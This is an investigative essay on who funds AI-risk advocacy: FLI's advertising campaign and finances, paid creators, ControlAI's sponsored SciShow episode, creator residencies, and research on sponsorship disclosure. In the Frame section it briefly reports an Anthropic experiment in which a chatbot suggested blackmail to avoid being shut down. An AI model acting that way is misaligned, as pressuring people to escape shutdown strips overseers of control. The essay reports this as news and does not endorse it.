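On 9 February 2026 the institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation. The launch announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), named Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. The institute said it "could spend up to" $8 million, beginning with a six- or seven-figure sum in each state, though press reports usually describe an $8 million campaign.

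North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online advertising, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). The institute had planned to give the same amount to all the accelerator's creators in a year. The full $8 million would exceed its media and outreach spending for 2025.

The two main advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", each last a minute. They show children riding bikes and reading, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters at work. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) quotes much of the narration. In one advertisement, the narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. In the other, the narrator says "our hands built America", and the advertisement ends with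 the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The narration that Combs and Cardinal & Pine quote does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

A few months earlier, the same institute had recruited hundreds of public figures to support a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A viewer persuaded by pictures of carpenters to support some regulation might be surprised that the sponsor wants to go much further. Extinction ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's polling, which suggests a practical reason for the difference between the advertising and the petition.

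The institute left much of its position out of the sixty seconds that most viewers will see, but that doesn't make the advertisements deceptive. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that companies are designing AI to replace people "as companions, as therapists, as lovers", and he seems to see this and extinction as parts of the same danger. In the interview, he called for outside testing of AI systems before release, as governments require for drugs. This is a moderate demand that a person can support without believing AI could cause extinction. Campaigns generally lead with what their audience already cares about, and the institute has published its more radical position under its own name.

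Megan Garcia, the campaign's most prominent supporter, has a 14-year-old son who killed himself after long conversations with an AI chatbot. She sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, which later settled, and she testified to Congress before taking a leading role in the campaign. The institute gave her a larger audience for views she already held.

Surveys already showed that most Americans wanted government rules for AI, so the Future of Life Institute's advertising did not have to create that feeling. Still, the institute describes the advertising as the start of a "pro-human movement", which invites the suspicion that it is paying to create public support. The institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* reports that 83% of Americans agree that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". This evidence is less useful than the earlier surveys because few people would reject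 that statement, and a legislator could learn almost nothing from it about which law the public would accept.

### The search for ordinary messengers

In September 2026, *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), a commentary from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reported that a marketing firm called People First was recruiting paid creators for the Protect What's Human campaign. By its account, the recruitment page asked for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians, veterans and ordinary families who keep their communities running, and repeatedly mentioned hard work, family, faith and freedom. Creators would work from a common brief, revise their posts and be paid in 10 to 15 working days, however few followers they had.

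The institute's launch announcement does not mention People First or paid creators, and neither do the reports by Combs and Cardinal & Pine. The connection therefore depends on Huxiu, which is not always careful. Its summary says the $8 million was for recruiting ordinary people to spread stories about AI risk, but the article reports that the $1.2 million for North Carolina paid for television, streaming and social media advertising.

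Huxiu's description matches the way People First normally works. On its *Our Approach* page, the firm claims more than 20,000 creators and offers clients "real people, ready to champion your cause". It explains on its *Tutorial Videos* page that some campaigns are open only to creators from a particular state, age group, gender or ethnicity. In *Share Your Support for Core American Values*, it invited people "from all walks of life" to apply for another campaign and promised paid work whatever their follower count. In a 2022 press release, it listed briefing creators and editing their copy among its services. These methods make Huxiu's account plausible, but they can't prove that the firm had a particular client.

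If the account is right, the campaign comes close to astroturfing, which means presenting an organised, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. A teacher paid to post may sincerely fear what AI is doing to her pupils, but if the post is unlabelled, her followers would assume that writing it was her own idea. People First sells its service by arguing that people trust other people more than they trust advertisements. That advantage shrinks once the audience realises that the post is an advertisement, so a firm like this has a commercial reason to prefer labels that are easy to miss.

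In its *DOs and DONTs*, People First tells creators that they must follow the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure guidelines when they use a shared post for a brand collaboration. But a post urging AI regulation probably falls outside those guidelines. Huxiu's account of the recruitment page does not mention whether creators had to disclose the payment. The industry-backed group Build American AI, on the other side of the debate, also pays influencers.

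### Where the institute's money comes from

Most of the money the institute has ever received came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a gift that Longterm Wiki puts at $665.8 million. The institute's finances page calls the gift "major" and "unconditional" without stating the amount, but tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* make the wiki's figure credible.

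| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

The institute lost about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, presumably because the donated cryptocurrency sold for less than its recorded value. Its 2022 expenses of $379 million are more puzzling, since they were over 20 times what it spent in either 2021 or 2023. By the end of 2024 it had only $5.1 million in net assets. Yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025, did little fundraising, and reports that it covered the difference from "funds functioning as an endowment".

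The institute's 2024 balance sheet is too small to include an endowment of that size. The most likely explanation is that in 2022 the institute moved much of Buterin's gift to one or more related organisations, which now support its work. The institute paid its president, Max Tegmark, in 2022, but a related organisation has paid him since, which also suggests such a move. This arrangement is not improper, and many charities keep an endowment in a separate body. But anyone who relies on the institute's own tax return will badly underestimate the money available to support it.

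The institute publishes more about its spending than the law requires. Its figures for 2025, taken from audited accounts, include $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations, $6.5 million for contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million for media and outreach, and $5 million for staff. These figures do not show the full cost of persuading the public, because some of the grants also paid for that. The institute's *2025 Grants* lists a grant to an initiative called "Unmasking AI", whose goals included public awareness and changes in regulation. It is also unclear which category covers payments to individual creators.

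The most unusual thing about the institute's finances is that, unlike the Tarbell Center, it already has its money and doesn't need to keep its donors happy. The institute reports that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This independence also means that no outside funder can easily restrain it if its advertising goes too far. Critics sometimes overlook this and treat the institute's funding like the rest of the AI safety community's. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, The Dossier's attack on a different advocacy group, calls the institute "another EA-funded entity".

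The Future of Life Institute refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build AGI. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, although Musk paid for its first grant programme for AI safety research. The ban does not cover these companies' investors. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has donated to the institute and is one of its five directors. The institute says that he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors, and that no other donor influences its positions.

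### Public proposals and an unnamed funder

Creators can also seek money for work on AI risk on Manifund, where anyone can read the proposals. In his, Lebedev names his other funders and says he would spend the money on his own time, editors, animators and travel. He adds that the most likely cause of failure would be YouTube not recommending his videos widely enough. A supporter who vouched for him mentioned that Lebedev had been a mentor on the Frame Fellowship, a programme for AI creators, so readers can consider that connection when they weigh the praise.

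Other applicants are just as open about their goals. The team behind Doom Debates, a show that Liron Shapira hosts, hopes to make it common knowledge that experts, leaders and celebrities regard superintelligence as an urgent danger, as it explains in Manifund's *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*.

The creator of the Ethan Nelson YouTube channel asked for help with a "strategic pivot" into AI safety in a Manifund proposal, *Scaling public understanding of AI alignment and existential risk*. The channel had supported itself until then, but the creator argued that it could not afford the professional editing the new subject needed. Critics who think grants draw creators towards extinction risk could fairly cite this proposal. A creator with a sincere new interest and no budget would write the same thing, but because the page is public, people can at least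 debate which explanation is right.

People who watch a video rarely read the grant application behind it, even when Manifund has made it public. But a journalist or a suspicious viewer can find the application in a few minutes.

A funder took the opposite approach in a 2025 open call on a discussion forum for effective altruists. It offered grants to video makers, social media campaigners and protest organisers to raise awareness of existential risks from AI or of "s-risks", outcomes that involve suffering on an enormous scale. Applicants could also seek grants to advocate a pause in AI development until people can ensure that it is safe. The funder wanted organisers who could mobilise large groups quickly and repeatedly, and creators who "ship quickly and often". It would judge them by views, shares, turnout and news coverage, and pay more to those with a better record.

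The call doesn't name the funder or the donors, set a range for the grants or require recipients to disclose the support. Successful applicants presumably learned who was paying them, but people at a rally or watching a video would have known only if the grantee told them. The protesters may have been unpaid and sincere. Even so, money from an unnamed source for crowds and view counts fits the charge of astroturfing better than a television campaign whose sponsor announced it in a press release does.

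All six comments under the call were about whether publicising s-risks might make those outcomes more likely, and nobody asked who was offering the money.

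## Sponsored videos: ControlAI and established YouTube channels

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, has received far more views by paying other YouTube creators than from its own videos about the danger of superintelligent AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, a science channel with more than eight million subscribers, drew 1.8 million.

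### Why ControlAI buys audiences

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people, himself included, now get much of their information from creators. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until officials and voters understand the danger. Once enough of them do, he writes, countries can ban its development at home and enforce an international agreement through inspections and sanctions, as they have done with nuclear weapons.

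The videos serve the first step, and they also recruit people to write to legislators. Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI published 14 videos with creators who together had more than 20 million subscribers. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Miotti does not report how many of these people came from the videos. Even if 30,000 had come from the SciShow episode alone, that would be one for every 60 views, so nearly everyone who watched took in the message and did nothing further for the campaign.

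In Britain, emails to parliamentarians seem to have achieved less than meetings with them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers directly won over five to ten parliamentarians. ControlAI had more than 110 supporters in Parliament by January 2026, and it reports that about half of the parliamentarians its staff briefed later supported the campaign.

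### ControlAI's donors and aims

ControlAI's *About Us* describes the group as a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, and names no donors. Neither legal form requires ControlAI to name them publicly. The German parliament's lobbying register, which ControlAI's Washington organisation joined in January 2026, requires more disclosure. The organisation's entry lists one large donor, Secure Future Research, for February to December 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). Secure Future Research gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general purposes, which was almost all of the organisation's reported donations. The entry does not say who funds Secure Future Research.

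ControlAI as a whole must have had much more money than that. BlueDot paid Petr Lebedev, whose channel is much smaller, an average of $40,000 a video. At that rate, 14 videos would have cost $560,000, though ControlAI may not have paid for all of them. The rest of its income presumably went to the British company. Someone who wants to know whose money paid for the SciShow episode can therefore trace it to ControlAI, but not to whoever funded ControlAI.

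ControlAI also describes its aims differently to different audiences. The German register entry mentions safety standards and oversight for advanced AI. In posts about its British campaign, ControlAI (2025) calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". In his report to supporters and potential donors, Miotti calls for laws that prohibit superintelligence. These aims are compatible and all public, but someone who read only the register entry would have little idea that ControlAI wants superintelligence prohibited.

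### *We've Lost Control of AI*

Hank Green, an author and one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, hosted the SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, which came out at the end of October 2025. ControlAI sponsored the whole episode, which was about the subject the group campaigns on. Sponsors usually buy a short advertisement inside a video about something else, and viewers can easily tell the advertisement from the rest of the video.

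Green recommended ControlAI at the end of the episode, and the video's description encouraged viewers to use the group's tools for contacting politicians. The description's first line directs anyone who finds "these trends concerning" to a page on ControlAI's site made for SciShow viewers. *Silicon Valley Is Losing Control*, a web page that collects the openings of video descriptions, reproduces that line.

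SciShow opened the description of an earlier video, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, by stating that it produced the episode "in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute, which lists the video on its website. That wording is vaguer than "paid for by", but it comes before any appeal, whereas the description of the ControlAI episode put the appeal first. ControlAI also used the word "partnered" when it announced the new episode to its followers on 31 October, and it did not mention a payment.

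The episode's harshest critics easily identified ControlAI as the sponsor, and their main complaints do not include hiding the payment. They do not say whether Green named the sponsor aloud at the start or whether YouTube's paid-promotion label appeared. Those disclosures matter more to a casual viewer than anything in the video's description.

The fee and the terms of the deal are not public, so it is unclear whether ControlAI wrote, checked or approved any of the script. ControlAI worked closely with another channel, Rational Animations, on a different video. *RA x ControlAI video* explains that Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote that script with Miotti, adapting an existing document about extinction risk. ControlAI then gave extensive feedback over several rounds. Rational Animations published these details along with the script, so its audience could judge the sponsor's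 influence. SciShow may have involved ControlAI less, but it has not given its audience the same information.

One reader of the Rational Animations post praised the video and shared its concerns, but wished it had ended with general advice on AI risk. The reader thought an appeal to join ControlAI in particular was more likely to end up betraying viewers' trust.

### Green's unsponsored videos

Green also covers AI on his personal channel without a sponsor. He has interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. He has also interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders and critics of the AI companies' hype. In a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of opinions and took all of them seriously. He himself leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though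 he added that he was a very optimistic person.

Daniliants' *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality* summarises a video in which Green seems to worry most that a handful of companies increasingly decide, through recommendation systems and chatbots, what billions of people believe about the world.

The unsponsored interviews weaken the suspicion that ControlAI bought Green's interest in the subject. He interviewed Soares for an hour on his own channel without being paid. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, strongly objects to the SciShow episode, but his criticism unintentionally weakens the suspicion too. In the notes to *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, he describes a video on Green's own channel as "MUCH worse" than the sponsored one.

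Green's statement also raises a problem for SciShow, because he presented a sponsor's warning about a danger he leans towards doubting. Published accounts of the episode do not suggest that he told viewers about his doubts, which he shared with the newspaper roughly six months later. A presenter can fairly explain an argument he does not accept, but viewers who trust Green's judgement would probably have wanted to know what he thought.

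### The critics' charges

Two critics have examined the episode at length. Brown made *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts* and then the second video, which also covers other science channels. The other critic wrote an essay, *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025). He has a low opinion of nearly everyone involved and makes some careless claims, but he noticed something important in the script.

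Green quoted the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. The original calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. According to fromjason.xyz, Green read it almost word for word but left out "extinction", and the video's description does not use the word either. ControlAI's page for viewers uses it three times, including in the first sentence.

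This is a serious fault, because the signatories endorsed a specific claim and viewers heard a much vaguer one. But the change made the episode less alarming, which does not fit the usual accusation that sponsors pay creators to frighten people. It would also be an odd change for ControlAI to want, since Miotti boasts that his staff describe the danger to lawmakers "without mincing words". SciShow may have softened the language on its own, or both sides may have thought a milder message would persuade more people. Viewers who clicked through learned about extinction before writing to a politician, but most never clicked.

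Relying on Brown, the fromjason.xyz essay wrongly claims that the Nobel laureates Green mentioned had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines rather than the 2023 statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024, signed the 2023 statement, and Brown's later notes acknowledge that Hinton signed both documents. SciShow chose the document that matched its sponsor's cause. Brown's better point is that more laureates signed the Red Lines call, which lists disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations among the dangers.

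Brown's other factual objections vary in strength:

- He rejects the episode's comparison between AI and atomic power. Physicists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939 and the United States dropped atomic bombs in 1945, whereas research on neural networks goes back to the 1940s. AI looks slow by that measure and fast if the count starts with recent language models, so the comparison is debatable but hardly a lie.
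- He points out that Anthropic had switched off its model's safeguards for a weapons test that Green described. Testers do this deliberately, to find out what a model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Viewers still needed to know, because the test is evidence about misuse by people and says little about whether an AI would escape human control.

### Whose interests the message serves

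Both critics also believe that talk of extinction helps the AI industry. ControlAI once approached Brown about a collaboration, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has described an offer of her own. Brown looked into the group and concluded, in a passage quoted in the fromjason.xyz essay, that it seemed to be "acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry". According to the essay, ControlAI wants the government to license AI models, which would protect the largest companies from open-source competitors.

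Miotti answered this charge in *Superintelligent AI*, an interview on another science channel. He agreed that the companies exaggerate their technology to raise money. But he argued that anyone who believes the warning about extinction should want to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and that a ban would cut their market value. He said that if Apple were developing nuclear weapons, nobody would dismiss the news as hype for the next iPhone.

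His answer is convincing for a ban, which would stop the companies from pursuing their central goal, but less so for licensing, because a large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Neither critic shows that an AI company has given ControlAI money. ControlAI could address much of the suspicion by naming its donors.

The critics also accuse ControlAI of distracting people from the harm that AI already does. Miotti replied that people can care about several problems at once and that the companies benefit when campaigners fight each other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) supports his first point. It reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about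 present harms. The experiments measured what people felt after reading short texts, so they do not show whether journalists or legislators have less time for other problems.

The criticism best supported by the episode itself is that it lends SciShow's authority to a disputed claim. An earlier draft of fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down* says Green's delivery "makes you feel like the world reached a consensus". It adds that the episode draws its case from ControlAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety. People watch SciShow largely to learn what scientists have established, but experts disagree about extinction from AI far more than they do about most of the channel's subjects. An episode built on one side's sources can make the question seem settled.

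The same problem can arise without any payment. The host who interviewed Miotti usually debunks false claims about vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. He had ended an earlier video by directing viewers to ControlAI, and he did not say in his introduction whether the group had paid for it. He told his audience that he did not know exactly where he stood on AI, which gave them a reason for caution that a sponsorship label would not have given.

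### What a disclosure does to an audience

Experiments on advertising show that people often fail to notice a disclosure. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 adults an advertisement written as a news article, varying the wording and position of its label. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. More did so when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "presented by", which suggests that "in partnership with" may also be less effective. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, about 90% of people looked at a label in the middle of the article, 60% at one below it and 40% at one above it.

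Viewers have less chance to skip a label in a video, but its effect depends on how long it stays on screen. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2012), in *Sponsorship Disclosure*, showed 116 people a television programme containing a brand, with either no sponsorship notice or one lasting three or six seconds. The longer notice made viewers more critical of the sponsored content, which made them somewhat less favourable to the brand. Both notices helped people remember the brand, so disclosing its sponsorship may help a nonprofit that wants more people to know its name.

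Eisend, van Reijmersdal, Boerman and colleagues (2020) pooled about 60 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*. On average, disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and resist it. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and their trust in the message and its source, though these average effects were small. Disclosing a sponsor therefore probably won't destroy an audience's trust in a creator or cancel the effect of the message.

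These results apply only partly to advocacy. The findings about attention should apply fairly well, since a viewer can miss the name of a charity as easily as the name of a shoe company. The findings about trust apply less well. Most of the studies measured opinions of a brand, whereas ControlAI wants people to believe a claim about the future and write to a politician. Viewers also know what a shoe company wants from them, but most would have learned little about ControlAI's motives from its name, just as they would from the Tarbell Center's. Some may have trusted the message more because the sponsor was a nonprofit.

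Research on political advertising offers a closer comparison. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) tested an attack ad from an outside group with an unfamiliar name. Participants who also saw information about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack, which suggests that they discounted the ad. An election attack ad differs in many ways from a science video, but the result implies that a disclosure works better when it identifies the interests behind an unfamiliar name. SciShow could have told viewers at the start that ControlAI paid for the episode and campaigns to ban superintelligence, but it could have named ControlAI's funders only if the group had been willing to disclose them.

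## Creator residencies: Frame and Plz Don't Kill Us

Each of ControlAI's sponsorships paid for a single video. A residency instead brings creators together for several weeks, trains them and introduces them to AI safety researchers, in the hope that they will keep covering the subject after they go home. The funder has less say over any one video, but the effect may last longer. Two residencies ran in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026.

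The Frame Fellowship grew out of an idea at Manifund, the grants website. In *Find funding fast*, one of Manifund's organisers recalls thinking that there should be "something like MATS, but for TikTok creators" (MATS trains AI safety researchers). Mox, a workspace linked to Manifund, first advertised a three-month programme for 20 people in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*. Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate who had turned down a consulting job to work on AI safety, then founded a smaller version with Austin Chen of Manifund.

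Plz Don't Kill Us was the idea of Aella, a writer, data scientist and sex worker with a large online following, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven. Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, is a conference centre for the rationalist community. Rationalists study how to reason better, and they began worrying about AI early. Most of the details below come from Singh's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026) and *Transformer*'s *Plz Don't Kill Us*.

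| | Frame Fellowship | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to March 2026 (eight weeks) | July 2026 (one month) |
| Creators | 11, from more than 150 applicants | Nearly 60 |
| Base | San Francisco, with a closing event at Lighthaven | Lighthaven |
| Rule on content | 60% about AI's effects on society | One video a day, on any subject |
| Named backers | Manifund, Mox and Explainable | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (part of the cost) |

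### Frame and the work that followed it

The fellows interpreted Frame's 60% rule broadly. One explained a well-known graph of AI progress, and another listed ways to oppose OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly discusses AI and jobs. She said in the *Washington Post* report, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran, that about 70% of her audience are women and that her followers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

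The fellows published more than 260 pieces, which Singh estimates drew over 7 million views. That is an average of about 27,000 views per piece, and the total is roughly four times the views of ControlAI's SciShow episode.

The training included advice on getting attention. At the closing event, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested using blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", then got 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in Anthropic's paper. A new creator could easily conclude from his story that the most frightening accurate word makes the best title.

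It is less clear what the fellows received. *The Frame Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on an effective altruism website, advertised flights, housing, a stipend, meals and production resources. But Sixsmith explains in *AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship* that one of the fellows appealed on Manifund for up to $12,500 for flights, accommodation and food. Singh calls the funding "generous" but gives no budget, and describes the group's shared house as unofficial.

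About 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, BlueDot and the Seismic Foundation. ControlAI had also been one of Frame's partners. Mateus De Sousa, whose videos cover AI politics, was hired by Seismic and won a grant from the Future of Life Institute to continue full-time for a year. Vin Sixsmith had won the grand prize in the institute's Keep the Future Human contest before he joined Frame. He had already applied to the institute's Digital Media Accelerator when he made his appeal.

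These later payments probably influence fellows more than the 60% rule does. A creator who decided during eight weeks at Frame that fears of extinction were overblown could still satisfy the rule, but would have little chance of working for ControlAI. Creators can work that out without being told. Most vocational training has a similar effect, and a fellow who already shares ControlAI's fears may be glad to find paid work. But viewers who want to judge a former fellow's independence need to know who pays for the videos now.

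Frame worked more closely with its partners in its second round, which ran from 7 September to 15 November 2026 with 14 fellows. Singh had offered AI safety organisations an "Amplifier" track that would embed fellows to "amplify your messages". *Meet the fellows* (Singh, 2026) lists at least six of the 14 as assigned to outside organisations. One was to turn the Center for AI Safety's research into popular videos, and another was to help MATS attract applicants. This work resembles public relations more than independent commentary, so the audience has more reason to want to know about the arrangement.

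Singh had earlier proposed a programme that would have given creators far less freedom than Frame gave its fellows. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) sought up to $55,000 to pay creators by views, from $100 for a video with at least 5,000 views to $400 for one with more than 100,000. Creators would receive briefs with talking points, and Singh's team would check each video for accuracy before publication, but creators could present the material in their own way. The proposal does not mention telling viewers about the payment.

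### Who paid for Plz Don't Kill Us

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI extinction risk, partly funded Plz Don't Kill Us. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, and he and its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the programme's organisers, who goes by keltan, also works for MIRI, whereas the Tarbell Center says that its donors stay out of its work.

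The total cost is uncertain. According to Winsome Marketing's *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* (2026), the organisers wanted to raise $800,000 and had about 60% of it, through MIRI and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. That would be about $480,000, or $8,000 for each eventual resident. Winsome is a marketing agency, and its blog post retells an interview with Aella, probably the *San Francisco Standard* Q&A that Gazetteer SF mentions in *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow*.

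*Transformer* confirms MIRI's support, but gives no sum and does not mention the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Winsome also says residents had to post about existential risk every day, which contradicts the rule *Transformer* reports. Winsome's figures may still be right, but the organisers or funders need to confirm them.

The programme housed residents at Lighthaven for free and also offered a $2,000 stipend. Gazetteer SF reports that the stipend made online commenters suspicious, and that one asked, "What's the catch?"

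### Influence without instructions

The organisers said there was no catch and repeatedly told residents that they did not have to post about AI. Videos had to last at least 15 seconds and could not be needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed", and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave the house.

Fernandez had been more explicit before the programme began, writing in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk* (Fernandez, 2026) that the goal was to get far more people to hear about the danger. The two positions are consistent if the organisers were investing in people rather than in particular videos. They thought creators would be more convincing if they came to the subject on their own, and they hoped to have friends among the creators who later became famous. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," keltan told *Transformer*.

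Fernandez said he would encourage a resident who thought extinction risk shouldn't be taken seriously to make a video saying so. *Transformer*'s reporter watched hundreds of the residents' videos and saw none that made this argument. At a July protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI, she also recognised posters made at the residency.

Several features of the programme could produce this agreement without any instructions:

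- Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admission decisions, and nearly every resident the reporter spoke to had applied because of Aella. A deliberately offensive question on the application form put off people who would not enjoy the hosts' company. Some residents already worried about extinction and came for that reason, although they disliked short videos.
- The hosts supplied the housing, the visiting experts and the introductions to celebrities. Residents who admired them had reason to want their approval. Fernandez acknowledged that there would always be "some incentive to agree with people around you who are running a thing".
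- Residents spent their days and most of their evenings together, often with people who had thought about AI for years. A newcomer with doubts would have needed to defend them against much better-prepared opponents, and then go to breakfast with those opponents.

The reporter's finding is suggestive but limited. Nearly 60 people posting daily for a month would make up to about 1,800 videos, so she probably missed many. Most creators also have no reason to publicly dispute a danger that their followers rarely discuss.

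The residents did not repeat every criticism of AI. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, made a TikTok correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. It had more than 6 million views, nearly as many as Singh estimates for everything Frame's fellows published. The video is good evidence that residents could defend the industry on some points, but weaker evidence that they could do so on extinction risk, because someone who fears extinction can still accept that data centres use less water than critics say.

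*Transformer*'s publisher, the Tarbell Center, has received money from Tallinn, whose fund reportedly supported Plz Don't Kill Us, and from the Future of Life Institute, which has paid at least one Frame fellow. The article identifies Tarbell as the publisher but does not mention the shared donors. Any effect of these donations would presumably have been to make the coverage kinder, which makes the article's unfavorable finding about the missing videos more believable.

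### Fernandez's defence

Fernandez does not claim that the programme will raise the standard of debate. He calls himself and his allies "essentially promoters of a kind of mass moral panic". He uses the phrase to remind himself that people who spread false alarms also felt sure they were right, which he thinks gives campaigners like him a duty to be unusually reasonable. He does not mean that the fear is groundless.

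He nevertheless expects the residents' videos to be less careful, on average, than the work of established AI safety communicators. He supports making them because he thinks AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives and more people should know. He considers the objection that weak arguments could discredit the cause, since a sceptic will judge it by the typical argument rather than the best one. He finds this logical but too clever, and says a complicated objection must be very strong to defeat a simple argument.

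That reply is unconvincing, because the objection is not especially complicated and evidence could show whether poor videos put sceptics off. His better argument is that reach and care trade off, and that a field whose videos mostly reach technically minded young men has probably given reach too little weight.

He would correct a creator who carelessly misled people, and eventually disown one who kept doing it. He also promised a conduct policy forbidding misleading content and incitement to violence. Days before the launch, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written about extinction risk, and Fernandez spent eight hours reconsidering whether to run the programme.

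### The charge of astroturfing

When applications opened, the investor Marc Andreessen shared the link and called the core of the movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". *Transformer*'s *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he has also dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as propaganda. Others suspected the programme was an attempt to manufacture a grassroots movement.

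*Transformer* asked the residents about that suspicion, and most were unconcerned. One, Camden, agreed that the programme fitted "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people connect with their work.

Camden conceded too much. Astroturfing requires an organised, funded campaign, which both residencies plainly were, but someone must also present the campaign as spontaneous. The organisers were open about what they were doing. They gave interviews, advertised their mentors and published their reasons. *Open Thread 431*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, jokingly announced Plz Don't Kill Us as "the short-form-video arm of our conspiracy". Few people would mistake the residents for a cross-section of the public, since one of their posters at the protest demanded the return of "our glorious transhumanist future".

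Wyn's reply misses the main concern, because critics can accept that creators need money and still object if the audience does not know where it comes from. A person scrolling through TikTok sees one short video, not the programme's website. Avalon Warren, a resident with more than 1.3 million followers, used to post mostly about hair, make-up and fashion. In July she posted about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her interest may be sincere, but her followers would understand the change better if they knew she was spending the month as a guest of people who fear extinction from AI.

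The posting rules that *Transformer* describes do not require residents to mention this, although some did. One resident cycled much of the way from Chicago, filming strangers' predictions about AI, and told followers of the travel page, *bike trip*, that the bootcamp was "run by people worried about AI". The charge of astroturfing therefore fails for anyone who read that statement.

The charge could become more serious later. If keltan's hope comes true and the organisers ask a former resident for help in several years, the resident might make a video as a favour. The organisers would not pay for it and no sponsorship label would apply, so the audience would see only a celebrity who had decided to speak up.

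Andreessen's complaint about dark money is partly fair. MIRI's support is public, but it covered only part of the cost, and the report about the Survival and Flourishing Fund remains unconfirmed. His complaint about a Berkeley lifestyle is harder to take seriously because the venture capital firm he co-founded, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), runs a creator programme across the bay.

The firm's New Media Fellowship lasts eight weeks and centres on dinners and events in San Francisco. a16z chose 65 people from more than 2,000 applicants for the first group, and Andreessen was a listed speaker. A second group of 65 started on 20 April 2026. The firm calls the programme a community with "immense cultural power" (*New Media Fellowship*, 2026) and tells applicants that they may work on a product launch at one of the companies it has invested in.

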